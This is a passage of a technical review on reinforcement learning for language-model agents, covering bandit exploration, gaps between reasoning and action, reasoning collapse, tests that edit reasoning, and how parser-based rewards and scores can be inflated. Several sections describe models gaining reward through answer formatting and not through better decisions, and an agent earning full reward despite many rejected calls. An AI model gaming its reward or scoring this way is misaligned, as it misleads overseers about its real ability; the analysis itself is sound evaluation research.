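An agent learns only from commands it has tried. If a blackjack agent never hits on 16, it can't learn what hitting would have earned, however the return is divided among its tokens. Training the reasoning improves play only if the reasoning depends on the cards and the command depends on the reasoning. In experiments, some agents explored too little, some ignored their own calculations, and some reasoned without regard to the situation.

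### How many commands an agent tries

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied exploration with multi-armed bandits. A bandit has several arms, and each gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player must divide a limited number of steps between trying new arms and using the best one found so far. In the main version, the arms were buttons named after colours, their average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and an episode lasted 50 steps.

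The models were Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt listed earlier choices and rewards, asked for brief reasoning and required an ending such as "ACTION=green". The parser f was an extraction function that applied a series of regular expressions and took the last match. If it found no valid action, the program pressed a random button and, during training, subtracted 5 from the reward. Schmied and colleagues found this penalty essential at all model sizes, and models soon learned to write valid actions.

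Coverage is the share of arms that the agent has chosen at least once. With 10 arms, the 2B model covered 40% and the two larger models 65%, averaged over 64 bandits. Without reasoning, all three covered only about 25%. With 20 arms, even the largest models reached just 45%. Coverage stopped growing after about ten steps because the models kept returning to the best arm they had found. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) tries every arm once before choosing between them.

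Sampling varied text does not guarantee varied commands, since nearly all the reasoning may lead to the same button. An agent that gives an untried arm a probability of 0.001 at each step has only a 5% chance of trying it within 50 steps. At the paper's default evaluation temperature of zero, new choices come mainly from changes in the history, so the coverage figures are probably weak evidence of how much random sampling would help.

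The fallback rule can also inflate coverage. Suppose an agent's own choices cover only four of ten arms, but 10% of its outputs can't be parsed and lead to random presses. After 50 steps, its expected coverage would be about 64%. A coverage figure is hard to interpret without the rate of parse failures.

The small model had a second problem, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They gave the models histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even though another had given higher rewards. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it strongly preferred the best action it had seen.

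Arm names also affect exploration. When the arms were named with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with 10 arms and 60% with 20. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested this effect directly on newer models. Its bandits had three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so one try was enough to learn an arm's value. In one scenario, the agent recommended clothes to a user. The table gives the regret, which is 0 for an agent that always picks the best arm and 1 for one that always picks the worst. UCB's regret was 0.15.

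| Names of the arms | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" to "Lowest", accurate | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" to "Lowest", swapped | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Clothes, best match pays most | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clothes, best match pays least | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With random strings, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB, which suggests that Gemma 2's poor exploration is not a fixed property of language models. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo stayed with the worst arm almost throughout. This is partly a reasonable response to false information, since an agent that gets 25 from an arm called "Highest" has some reason to expect less from the others. But checking the others would have taken only two steps. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake, except when the names required knowledge about clothes.

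Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, giving −25, −50 and −75. This didn't change the best arm or the differences between arms, but the models explored much more when the rewards were negative. A warning about misleading names helped a little, and adding an explicit instruction to explore helped a lot. Each condition had only ten runs, so the large effects in the table are more reliable than the small ones.

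### Training an agent to explore

Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B models with PPO on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward relative to the best arm. With 10 arms, the 2B model's coverage fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher than it started.

A bonus of 1 for each arm not yet tried in the episode had a larger effect, raising coverage from 50% to 70% and bringing regret closer to UCB's. The bonus rewards novelty whether or not the information is useful. That works with ten arms, but an agent with thousands of possible file commands could collect bonuses for a long time without making progress.

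The most effective change was to have the surrounding program handle exploration by making the agent try every arm once at the start. The 27B model then nearly matched UCB without any training. It could evidently choose well among arms it had tried, so its main weakness was failing to try some arms at all.

Reasoning was important for learning by trial and error. When the 2B model trained without it, it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Raising the output limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model level with the trained 9B model. However, when the 2B model learned by imitating UCB's choices, it came close to UCB's regret with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the model could therefore carry out a good policy but had trouble finding one. This fits Hanna and Corrado's argument that thinking is useful mainly while a policy is still imperfect.

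Similar training helped in noughts and crosses, where each move changes the board. The 2B model's average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. When the prompt did not list the legal moves, the return reached only 0.45.

### Calculating one move and making another

Low coverage could mean that a model doesn't know when to explore. To test this, Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a value for every arm and choose accordingly. In the version they used for training examples, the value of an arm with average reward m after n tries is

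m + √(1/n)

An arm with an average of 0.54 after four tries has a value of 1.04, and one with an average of 1.13 after three tries has a value of 1.71. An untried arm has an infinite value, so it always ranks first.

The model had 2,048 tokens per step for its reasoning. Schmied and colleagues counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right arm, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By this standard, 87% of the reasoning texts were correct. After correct reasoning, the model took the optimal action only 21% of the time and the greedy action 58% of the time. This is the "knowing-doing gap". The paper's chart doesn't make clear whether 21% and 58% are shares of all steps. If they are, the shares after correct reasoning are about 24% and 67%, and the conclusion changes little.

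An action counts as greedy if it picks the arm with the highest value among those already tried, unless that arm is also optimal, in which case the action counts as optimal. Once the agent has tried every arm, the greedy and optimal actions are always the same, so every greedy mistake happened while at least one arm was still untried. The gap is therefore a tendency to avoid untried arms, even straight after a calculation that favours one, and it may not extend to other kinds of decision.

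A parser that takes the last match could produce the same pattern if the model kept writing after its decision. Comparing a sample of full outputs with the executed actions would rule this out.

Smaller models may fail at the calculation itself. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test with three arms, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly on 13.7% of steps and acted on that reasoning 42% of the time. A version trained to read scientific papers reasoned correctly on 16.5% of steps and acted on that reasoning 50% of the time. Random guessing would identify the best of three arms a third of the time, so reasoning correctly probably required more than naming the right arm.

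In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) looked for a gap in much larger models. Each model managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, came and went. The tool call for placing an order required a written rationale, and a second model recorded which problems the rationale mentioned. A score of 0 matches a simple reordering rule that ignores all warning signs. A score of 1 matches a statistical program that receives the same weekly data as the model, plus the exact probabilities behind the simulation.

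| Model | Hidden problems named | Score | Ran out of stock, problem named | Ran out of stock, problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models noticed problems almost equally well, usually in the week the problems began, but their scores differed greatly. The last two columns cover only weeks with a real problem. Severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelves, so these columns don't show that naming a problem does harm.

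In the bandit task, Gemma calculated which arm to choose and then chose another, whereas in the individual STOCKTAKE cases the models identified the problem but responded to it badly. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that a port was congested but counted 104 units in transit as stock it could rely on, though many were stuck behind the congestion. Its decision to order nothing, after two weeks out of stock, followed from that mistaken rationale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reacted to a two-week canal closure by paying for air freight, fixing its shipping rates for four weeks and ordering 80 units when weekly demand was about 20. The large models therefore still turn correct beliefs into poor decisions, but STOCKTAKE is weak evidence that they ignore conclusions they have already reached.

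### When reasoning stops depending on the situation

An agent can also follow its reasoning faithfully when that reasoning no longer depends on the situation. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, call this "thought collapse" and observed it while training vision-language models with Zhai and colleagues' method. In the card game Points24, the model began to write that it should add a 10, whatever the cards or the formula so far, and then chose 10 even when that was illegal.

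Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both collapsed, and extending training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps didn't help. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to rewards that depend only on the final action, which leave the much longer reasoning text unsupervised. Collapse was rare in simpler tasks such as blackjack, which have short episodes and few actions.

Their remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), adds a corrector to training:

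1. The agent writes a thought and an action, and the program executes the action.
2. GPT-4o looks at the picture and the thought, checks whether the agent read the cards correctly and reasoned sensibly, and rewrites the thought if necessary. For Points24, it can call a Python program that finds formulas worth 24.
3. The program adds the corrected thought to a collection of all earlier corrections.
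4. The update combines PPO, based on the rewards, with supervised training on thoughts from the collection.

Keeping old corrections stops the agent from forgetting them as its behaviour changes. The table shows success rates on Points24.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone | 2.5% |
| Imitating corrected thoughts, without reinforcement learning | 11.0% |
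| GPT-4o with the Python program | 13.5% |
| GTR | 17.5% |

On ALFWorld with pictures but no text descriptions, GTR reached 17%, compared with 4% for reinforcement learning on outcomes alone. More than half of the gain on Points24 came from imitation, but the trained agent did better than GPT-4o, its corrector, so reinforcement learning also contributed. GTR also ended hopeless episodes early and rewarded valid formats, so the improvement may not come entirely from the corrector.

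GTR relies heavily on the outside model. Without the Python program, GPT-4o's corrections were poor and the agent did not improve. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on imitation, the agent made less progress and showed signs of collapsing again. Having a model score the thoughts instead of rewriting them raised returns somewhat but not the success rate. A team would gain little from GTR without a model that can already solve part of the task.

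Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a form of collapse that is harder to detect. The model writes varied reasoning, but the same variety appears for every input. In the notation used here, the entropy of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(z) = I(s; z) + H(z|s)

H(z|s) measures how much the reasoning varies within one situation, and the mutual information I(s; z) measures how much can be inferred about the situation from the reasoning. Suppose two situations are equally common. A healthy agent picks at random between two texts in the first and two different texts in the second, so both quantities equal 1 bit. A collapsed agent picks at random between the same two texts in both situations, so H(z|s) is still 1 bit but I(s; z) is zero. Monitoring only H(z|s) would not distinguish the two agents.

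To estimate the mutual information, the training program calculates the probability of each reasoning text in a batch under every prompt in that batch. It then counts how often the text's own prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed model would score about 1 in 64. The test needs no outside model. However, a high score doesn't prove that the reasoning is useful, because copying an irrelevant detail from the prompt would also make a text easy to match.

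During training, this measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, its best version correlated with task success at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is modest, so the measure works better as an early warning than as a substitute for testing the agent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to prompts whose attempts all earn similar returns. They prove that the part of the update that comes from rewards obeys

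size of update ≤ C × √Var(R|s)

where C is a constant. Penalties for drifting from the reference model and bonuses for entropy don't shrink in the same way. When returns hardly vary, these terms dominate the update, and they push the reasoning in the same direction whatever the situation. Poor exploration can therefore contribute to collapse: in a game without chance, an agent that always gives the same commands always gets the same return.

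Their solution is to rank prompts by the variance in returns and keep only the top ones, enough to account for, say, 90% of the total variance. With PPO and a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%. Scores on two math tasks, already above 90%, barely changed. With GRPO, the average gain over the four tasks was 3.7 points, though FrozenLake got 3.0 points worse. The benefit disappeared when chance largely determined the agent's movements on FrozenLake, because variance then reflects luck as much as the quality of the commands.

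Filtering also shortened training steps by 26% to 41% because it skips some updates. It therefore takes less compute than GTR, which needs a capable corrector at every step. But filtering can only select among attempts that the agent already makes, so it can't help on a task where every attempt fails in the same way. The language models in these tests had at most seven billion parameters, and the GTR models at most 13 billion, so neither study shows whether much larger models collapse under the same training.

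### Editing the reasoning to see what changes

Reading an agent's reasoning can't establish that it caused the command, since a model might choose a move first and then write a justification. A more direct test is to change the text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes replacing the model's reasoning z with a fixed text z′, keeping the images, instructions and parameters the same, and comparing π(a|s, z′) with π(a|s, z). Because only the text differs, it must cause any systematic difference in the decision.

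*Project Ariadne* (2026) defines a different test, in which the experimenter contradicts one step and the model regenerates everything after it. This measures the combined effect of the changed step and any later corrections. If the model corrects the contradiction in a later step, the command may stay the same even though it depended on the reasoning throughout.

Both tests need a baseline for chance. In the earlier blackjack example, the agent stands with probability 0.9 and hits with probability 0.1 after text A. Two commands sampled after that same text differ 18% of the time, so a 20% change in commands after an edit is little evidence that the edit had an effect.

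*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports several tests of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small text maze. The prompt contained the whole map but no earlier moves, so all the reasoning behind a move was in one output.

In the first test, they cut the reasoning short at many points and forced the model to choose a direction. The direction it would eventually take had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. The preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning explicitly announced a decision, the forced choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

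The second half of the reasoning could still matter when the forced choice doesn't change. The choice might stay the same because the later text keeps supporting it, and a different second half could change it. Okcu and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Choice switched to the suggested move |
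|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. One sentence could therefore change a decision that seemed settled. In another test, the model received the prompt from one decision and the beginning of the reasoning from another. It gave the move that went with the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the one that went with the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

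These results show that the text can control the command, but not that it is the source of the decision in an ordinary run. A planted sentence that gives a direction is close to an instruction, and the model might follow it even if its own reasoning usually just records an action it was already likely to take. An edit that leaves the command unchanged is also ambiguous, because the situation alone may determine the move. Zhai and colleagues' blackjack agent, for example, did equally well when trained without reasoning.

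How far a model follows planted text also depends on its training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test on 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions, with a plausible but wrong argument inserted for the worse action in each pair. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time and chose the better action 2.25% of the time. After training to judge actions, it followed the argument 28.25% of the time and chose the better action 50.75% of the time. Both pairs of figures add up to well under 100%, so some outputs probably contained no valid choice. The trained model is harder to mislead, but it would also be harder to correct by editing its reasoning.

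Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested whether correcting a model's reasoning improves its actions. They trained a separate model to predict whether unfinished reasoning would turn out correct and to steer that reasoning towards better continuations. With Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the driving model had planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its own turn arrow was yellow. With corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop.

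Correcting the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%. Karnik and colleagues then replaced the reasoning in 100 episodes.

| Reasoning given to the robot model | Task success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | 0% |
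| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The differences in success could be due to chance. Many gripper commands changed, but the number of changes alone doesn't show that the reasoning mattered. Reversing the intended action changed about as many commands as deleting the reasoning, and it did not make the arm move the opposite way. Some of the changes may also have occurred because the arm had reached slightly different positions earlier in the episode. To show that a command follows from the reasoning, an experiment has to check that the command changes in the direction the new text calls for.

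Okcu and colleagues' maze agent and the driving model pass that stricter test, but the robot model fails it. These experiments didn't test the strongest closed models, partly because the experimenter must be able to write into the middle of a model's reasoning. STOCKTAKE covers larger models, but it only compares rationales with outcomes and doesn't edit the rationales, so it can't show how far they determine the orders.

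## Training and scoring models against a parser

When a training program computes the reward from a parsed command, the model can increase its reward by choosing better commands or by writing them in a form that the parser accepts more often. If q is the probability that an output can be parsed and k is the probability that a parsed command is right, the success rate is q × k. A model with q = 0.5 and k = 0.6 succeeds 30% of the time. Training that only increases q to 0.95 raises the success rate to 57%, although the model's decisions are no better. Test scores have the same ambiguity because they also depend on parsed answers.

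### Penalties, partial credit and gates

A reward for correct commands already favors output the parser can read, but early in training the model may rarely earn that reward. If 1% of attempts are both readable and correct, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no success and therefore provide no training signal. Format rewards depend on whether the parser can read the output, so they can provide a signal in these groups.

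One design subtracts a fixed penalty γ for the wrong format:

r′ = r − γ × 1[wrong format]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula, with γ between 0 and 1, for Qwen reasoning models. These sometimes write the tag that closes their reasoning more than once and still answer correctly. Such an answer keeps a positive but smaller reward. The design only works if the program has a lenient way to find answers in badly formatted text.

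Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, instead give partial credit for each step towards a readable tool call. They train small models on tasks that another copy of the same model invents. The format reward is

r_format = 0.3 × tags + 0.3 × parse + 0.4 × norm

Each of the three terms is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the required tags are present, the second if the text between them parses, and the third if the program can convert the result to its standard form. The model earns up to 1 more for choosing the right tool, argument names and values.

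A third design pays nothing unless the output parses. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, used it to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For a readable output, the reward is

r = max(0, 0.2 + 0.3 × N + 0.5 × A − 0.1 × E)

where N is the share of expected calls with a matching tool name, A measures how many argument values are right, and E is the number of surplus calls.

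The table applies the three designs to a task that requires one call. For the fixed penalty, it assumes that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and γ = 0.5.

| Output | Fixed penalty | Partial credit | Zero unless it parses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Readable call, wrong tool and arguments | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Correct call with broken JSON inside the tags | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
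| No call at all | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit helps most when a model is far from the required format, because the model can get reward for the tags before it can write valid JSON. In Acikgoz and colleagues' runs, the format reward rose before the accuracy reward, and format errors almost disappeared. But the original model made few format errors, and every run included the format reward, so its contribution is unknown.

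The weakness of partial credit is that a readable call to the wrong tool earns half the maximum. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) uses a similar scheme for mathematics, in which a wrong number in perfect format can earn at least 2.5 of 7.5 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned its format points but failed to solve the problems. The paper recommends multiplying the format score by the correctness score instead of adding them, so that all wrong answers get about the same low score.

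Making the format reward smaller may not help with GRPO, because GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are wrong, but the parser can read seven of them. The readable attempts each get an advantage of 0.38 and the unreadable one gets −2.65, whether readability is worth 1 point or 0.01. Once all eight are readable, the format reward cancels out. Lasting harm is therefore most likely when making output readable also makes correct answers less likely, for example because short replies with little reasoning are easier to format.

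Evidence on multiplying scores is mixed. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) trained an agent for financial advisers with a correctness score that multiplied three parts: valid tool names, coverage of the required tools and accurate arguments. Adding the parts instead raised the rate of tool errors from 15% to 22%. This supports multiplication within the correctness score, but the comparison did not test the format check. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simple additive format rewards often worked best for mathematics, and that complicated rules could reduce accuracy. One rule, meant to stop the model from adding gibberish, allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer and caused training to collapse early.

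A strict gate prevents the model from earning points with readable wrong answers, but it gives no signal until the model produces a readable output by chance. Laskar and colleagues' reward is less strict and gives 0.2 for any readable call. It also gives 1 for making no call when none is appropriate, which creates another possible shortcut. In Glaive, one of their three datasets, 73.3% of the training examples require no call, so a model that never called a tool would earn 0.73 on average. The results don't suggest that the models learned this shortcut, because after reinforcement learning on Glaive, all six improved on xLAM, whose training examples all require calls.

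Supervised training avoids the missing early signal because the model sees correct, readable calls from the start. It gave the best score in 15 of Laskar and colleagues' 18 comparisons where the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When the questions came from different datasets, reinforcement learning won 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over supervised training was less than one point. The same scoring function produced the training reward and the test scores, so a model that only adapted to its parser would also have scored higher.

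A penalty can be too small, as in the blackjack example, where an unreadable output was penalized less than a likely loss. The same problem arises when a model has to state its confidence and could avoid a bad score by leaving it out. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore replaces an invalid confidence value with the worst possible one for that answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.5 for a missing answer box but never lets the total fall below zero, so an output that would have earned nothing anyway loses nothing by being unreadable.

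A large penalty can distort learning in the other direction. In the earlier GRPO example, with three successes in eight attempts, each failure had an advantage of −0.77. If one of the failures is unreadable and receives a reward of −5, the penalty Schmied and colleagues used with PPO, the four readable wrong attempts get an advantage of +0.13. GRPO would then reinforce wrong answers because they were readable.

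*TEMPO* (2026) limits this effect by setting the penalty separately for each group. With at least two readable attempts, an unreadable one gets the advantage

max(min(a) − 1, −5 × max(a))

where a is the list of the readable attempts' advantages. The first term puts unreadable attempts below the worst readable one, and the second limits the penalty when the readable attempts differ little. The limit can undo the intended ranking. If nine attempts have an advantage of 0.1 and one has −0.9, an unreadable attempt gets −0.5 and so ranks above the worst readable one.

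### The same answers in a different place

Adapting to a parser can also raise a model's scores on subjects outside its training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code. Researchers often take higher scores in other subjects as a sign that the learning transferred. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of this gain depends on the parser that extracts the answer.

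In one example, the model Qwen2.5-7B ended its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RLVR put the letter B inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer. Both answers were right, but a parser that reads only the box would mark the first as wrong. On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, training raised the score by 30.6 points with this parser and by 9.8 points, on the same outputs, with a parser that also read answers stated in the text.

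Lyu calls the difference the format gain. For a public parser f and a fixed parser ω, the definitions are

gain(f) = accuracy(trained model, f) − accuracy(base model, f)

format gain = gain(f) − gain(ω)

format share = format gain / gain(f)

In the ARC-Challenge example, the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%. The fixed parser looks for a letter in the box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, and after "option" or "choice". If it finds no letter, the answer counts as wrong for either model.

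Lyu ran seven pairs of base and trained models on eight tests with two prompts, then scored the outputs with parsers copied from public code. The main result covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests outside the training subjects. It pools 46 comparisons, each combining a model pair, a test, a prompt and a public parser. Lyu kept a comparison only if the gain was clearly positive, the fixed parser could read at least half of each model's outputs, and the rates for the two models were no more than 20 points apart. This left four pairs, all of models with seven billion parameters.

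The average gain was 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with the fixed one. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the 22.5 points (95% interval 77% to 87%), because training changed where the models wrote their answers. Among outputs that the fixed parser could read, 26.6% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from the trained models. The token limit does not explain this difference, because it was wider (34.7% against 81.9%) on questions where neither model reached the limit.

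The result could have been an artifact of the fixed parser, so Lyu had Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model wrote each one. Two read each response, a third settled disagreements, and no person checked the readings. The readings put the format share at 77%, but the sample was too small to show whether that differs from the 82%. When the fixed parser found a letter, the readings matched it 98.6% of the time. When it found none, the readings often still identified an answer, and those answers were more often correct for the trained models.

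The public parsers also disagreed with one another. The table shows their results for the ARC-Challenge example, all from the same 1,000 outputs.

| Parser | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals | "Answer:" followed by a letter | −1.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed parser | The box, then answers stated in the text | +9.8 |
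| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |

Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed parser found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs and in seven of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math parser found the correct letter in 43 of the base model's 56. The language-model readers scored both models as 90% accurate on a sample of 80 questions. Across all combinations of model pair, test and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured with public parsers differed by a median of 15 points.

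The 82% figure depends heavily on the models and parsers. Three Qwen pairs accounted for 98.5% of the pooled gain, and nearly all of it came from parsers that check the box first. With the Qwen2.5-Math parser, which also reads letters in the text, the format share was 56%.

Lyu wrote the prompts. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it did not. With a third prompt, from a pilot study, the share for one pair on MMLU was only 31%, compared with 88% and 86% with the main prompts. In the pilot, the base model often stated no answer, so a large part of the gain came from answering more questions.

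The result did not hold for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO. The pair's format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked, and the trained model boxed 14.8% when not asked, so the two differed little in where they wrote their answers. Size, training method or base model could explain why this pair differed from the smaller ones.

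On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and GSM8K, both base and trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed parser could read, so parsers that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Three other parsers, which can fall back on the last number in the text, showed smaller gains than the fixed parser. Format gains can still occur in mathematics. Lyu cites a 2026 study by Chang, Zhang and Wu in which format accounted for most of a strict scorer's gain within the training subject.

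Lyu did not reproduce any published scores, and the public code does not normally apply the box-first parsers to these three tests. The 82% therefore does not estimate the format share in published results, though the same problem could affect them. In a survey of 18 recent model releases, Lyu found 17 multiple-choice results from outside the training subjects, and at least 13 of them came from answers that a program extracted from text.

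A format gain still helps some users. If a program accepts only boxed answers, the trained model gives it more commands to execute. But a format gain is weak evidence that training in mathematics made the model better at science questions.

### Baselines that parsers misread

An earlier paper, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025), compared the base-model accuracy reported in seven reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results. Most of the seven had reported much lower scores, and some trained models did worse than a properly tested base model. Chandak and colleagues name answer formats and parsing among the possible causes, along with sampling temperature, output limits and a lack of examples in the prompt.

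*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 16.4 points when rewarded for format alone. The paper measured the untrained model at about 49%, whereas its standardized score was 64.3%. Correct rewards therefore raised the model to about 78%, while the format reward raised it to about 65%, barely above the standardized baseline. This suggests that better testing alone could have produced most of the format reward's gain, but the two starting scores come from different test setups.

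On LessWrong, one reader objected that a score of 49% was plausible because Qwen's paper reported 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that Qwen had used the full MATH dataset, and that two other papers reported about 64% on MATH-500. The reader also pointed out that a better test might raise the trained model's score by just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both models in the same way would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the trained models from the criticized papers had not been released. The reader concluded that those papers provided insufficient evidence.

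Lyu's study made that comparison for other released models. Better parsing helped the base models much more than the trained ones in the four smaller pairs, but it barely changed the gain from training in the 32-billion-parameter pair. The reader's objection was therefore reasonable, and a low baseline alone doesn't show how much of a gain is real.

### When malformed calls earn full reward

A parser can reject bad commands without discouraging them if the rejections barely affect the reward. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Maco-RL* while training Qwen3.5-27B on several kinds of agent task at once. One of these, Claw-Anything, covers office work with email, calendars and documents. Its reward combined task checks with a second language model's judgement, and any score of 0.70 or more earned the full reward of 1.

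After a malformed call, the agent received an error message and could try again, so an episode could earn a high score even if many of its calls were rejected. At training step 93, one episode earned the full reward despite 90 parser rejections in 144 turns. Two steps later, the parser rejected calls in all 256 Claw-Anything episodes used for training, and in 94.3% of their turns. The reward then collapsed. In one failed episode, the agent wrote "param" in a tag that required "parameter" and kept trying other wrong versions after each error message.

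Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to lenient grading. Credit assignment probably made it worse, because their training method compares whole episodes and so reinforces the rejected calls in a successful episode.

They restarted training three times from earlier checkpoints and added a new rule each time.

| Restarted from | New rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 per format error, with a minimum reward of zero | Performance degraded again at step 146 |
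| Step 130 | Cut the response budget from 128K to 64K tokens and the limit from 150 to 50 turns | Reward collapsed at step 187 |
| Step 170 | End the episode with zero reward at the first malformed call | Training stayed stable through step 270 |

The penalty of 0.1 per error would have reduced the reward for the episode with 90 rejections to zero. But an otherwise successful episode with one error still received 0.9, which could be above average for its group. Errors after the tenth did not reduce the reward further. The shorter limits left less time for repeated attempts but did not stop the agent from making errors.

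Ending the episode at the first malformed call removes any reward for succeeding after an error, but it also stops the agent from practising how to recover from its mistakes. That skill is useful because many programs let an agent retry after an error. If 1% of calls are malformed, this rule also cuts short about 39% of episodes that would otherwise take 50 calls.

We can't attribute the stable period to the last rule alone, because the earlier rules remained in force. Zhang and colleagues also tightened the grading so that only successful tool calls counted towards completion. Training stayed stable for the final 100 steps, longer than the 76 and 57 steps it lasted after the previous restarts, but each restart began from a different checkpoint, and they tried only one sequence of repairs.

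Tool use can also break down because of how training tasks are ordered. In a later stage of training, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of ordering four kinds of task. Training remained stable when every update mixed all four, but when each update used only one, the reward on Claw-Anything, one of the four kinds, fell to zero by step 25 and tool calls failed. They suggest that three consecutive updates on other tasks changed how the model used its tools before Claw-Anything came up again.

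### What to save and report

Saving the raw outputs along with the parsed commands makes most of these problems easier to find. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish the outputs behind their scores. Lyu shows why this is useful, since a laptop could rescore the models' outputs without training or running a model again.

Anyone reporting accuracy should also report parse-failure rates, separately for the base and trained models. Lyu recommends naming the parser and reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs. During training, a program should also track rejections per turn. In *Maco-RL*, tracking this rate would have revealed the episode whose reward looked perfect despite 90 rejections.

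Rescoring answers with a second parser shows whether a gain depends on the first. The second parser is most informative when it accepts answers in more forms than the training reward does. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), for example, a wrong format or an empty answer earns −2 during training, but the tests only require an answer that the program can extract.

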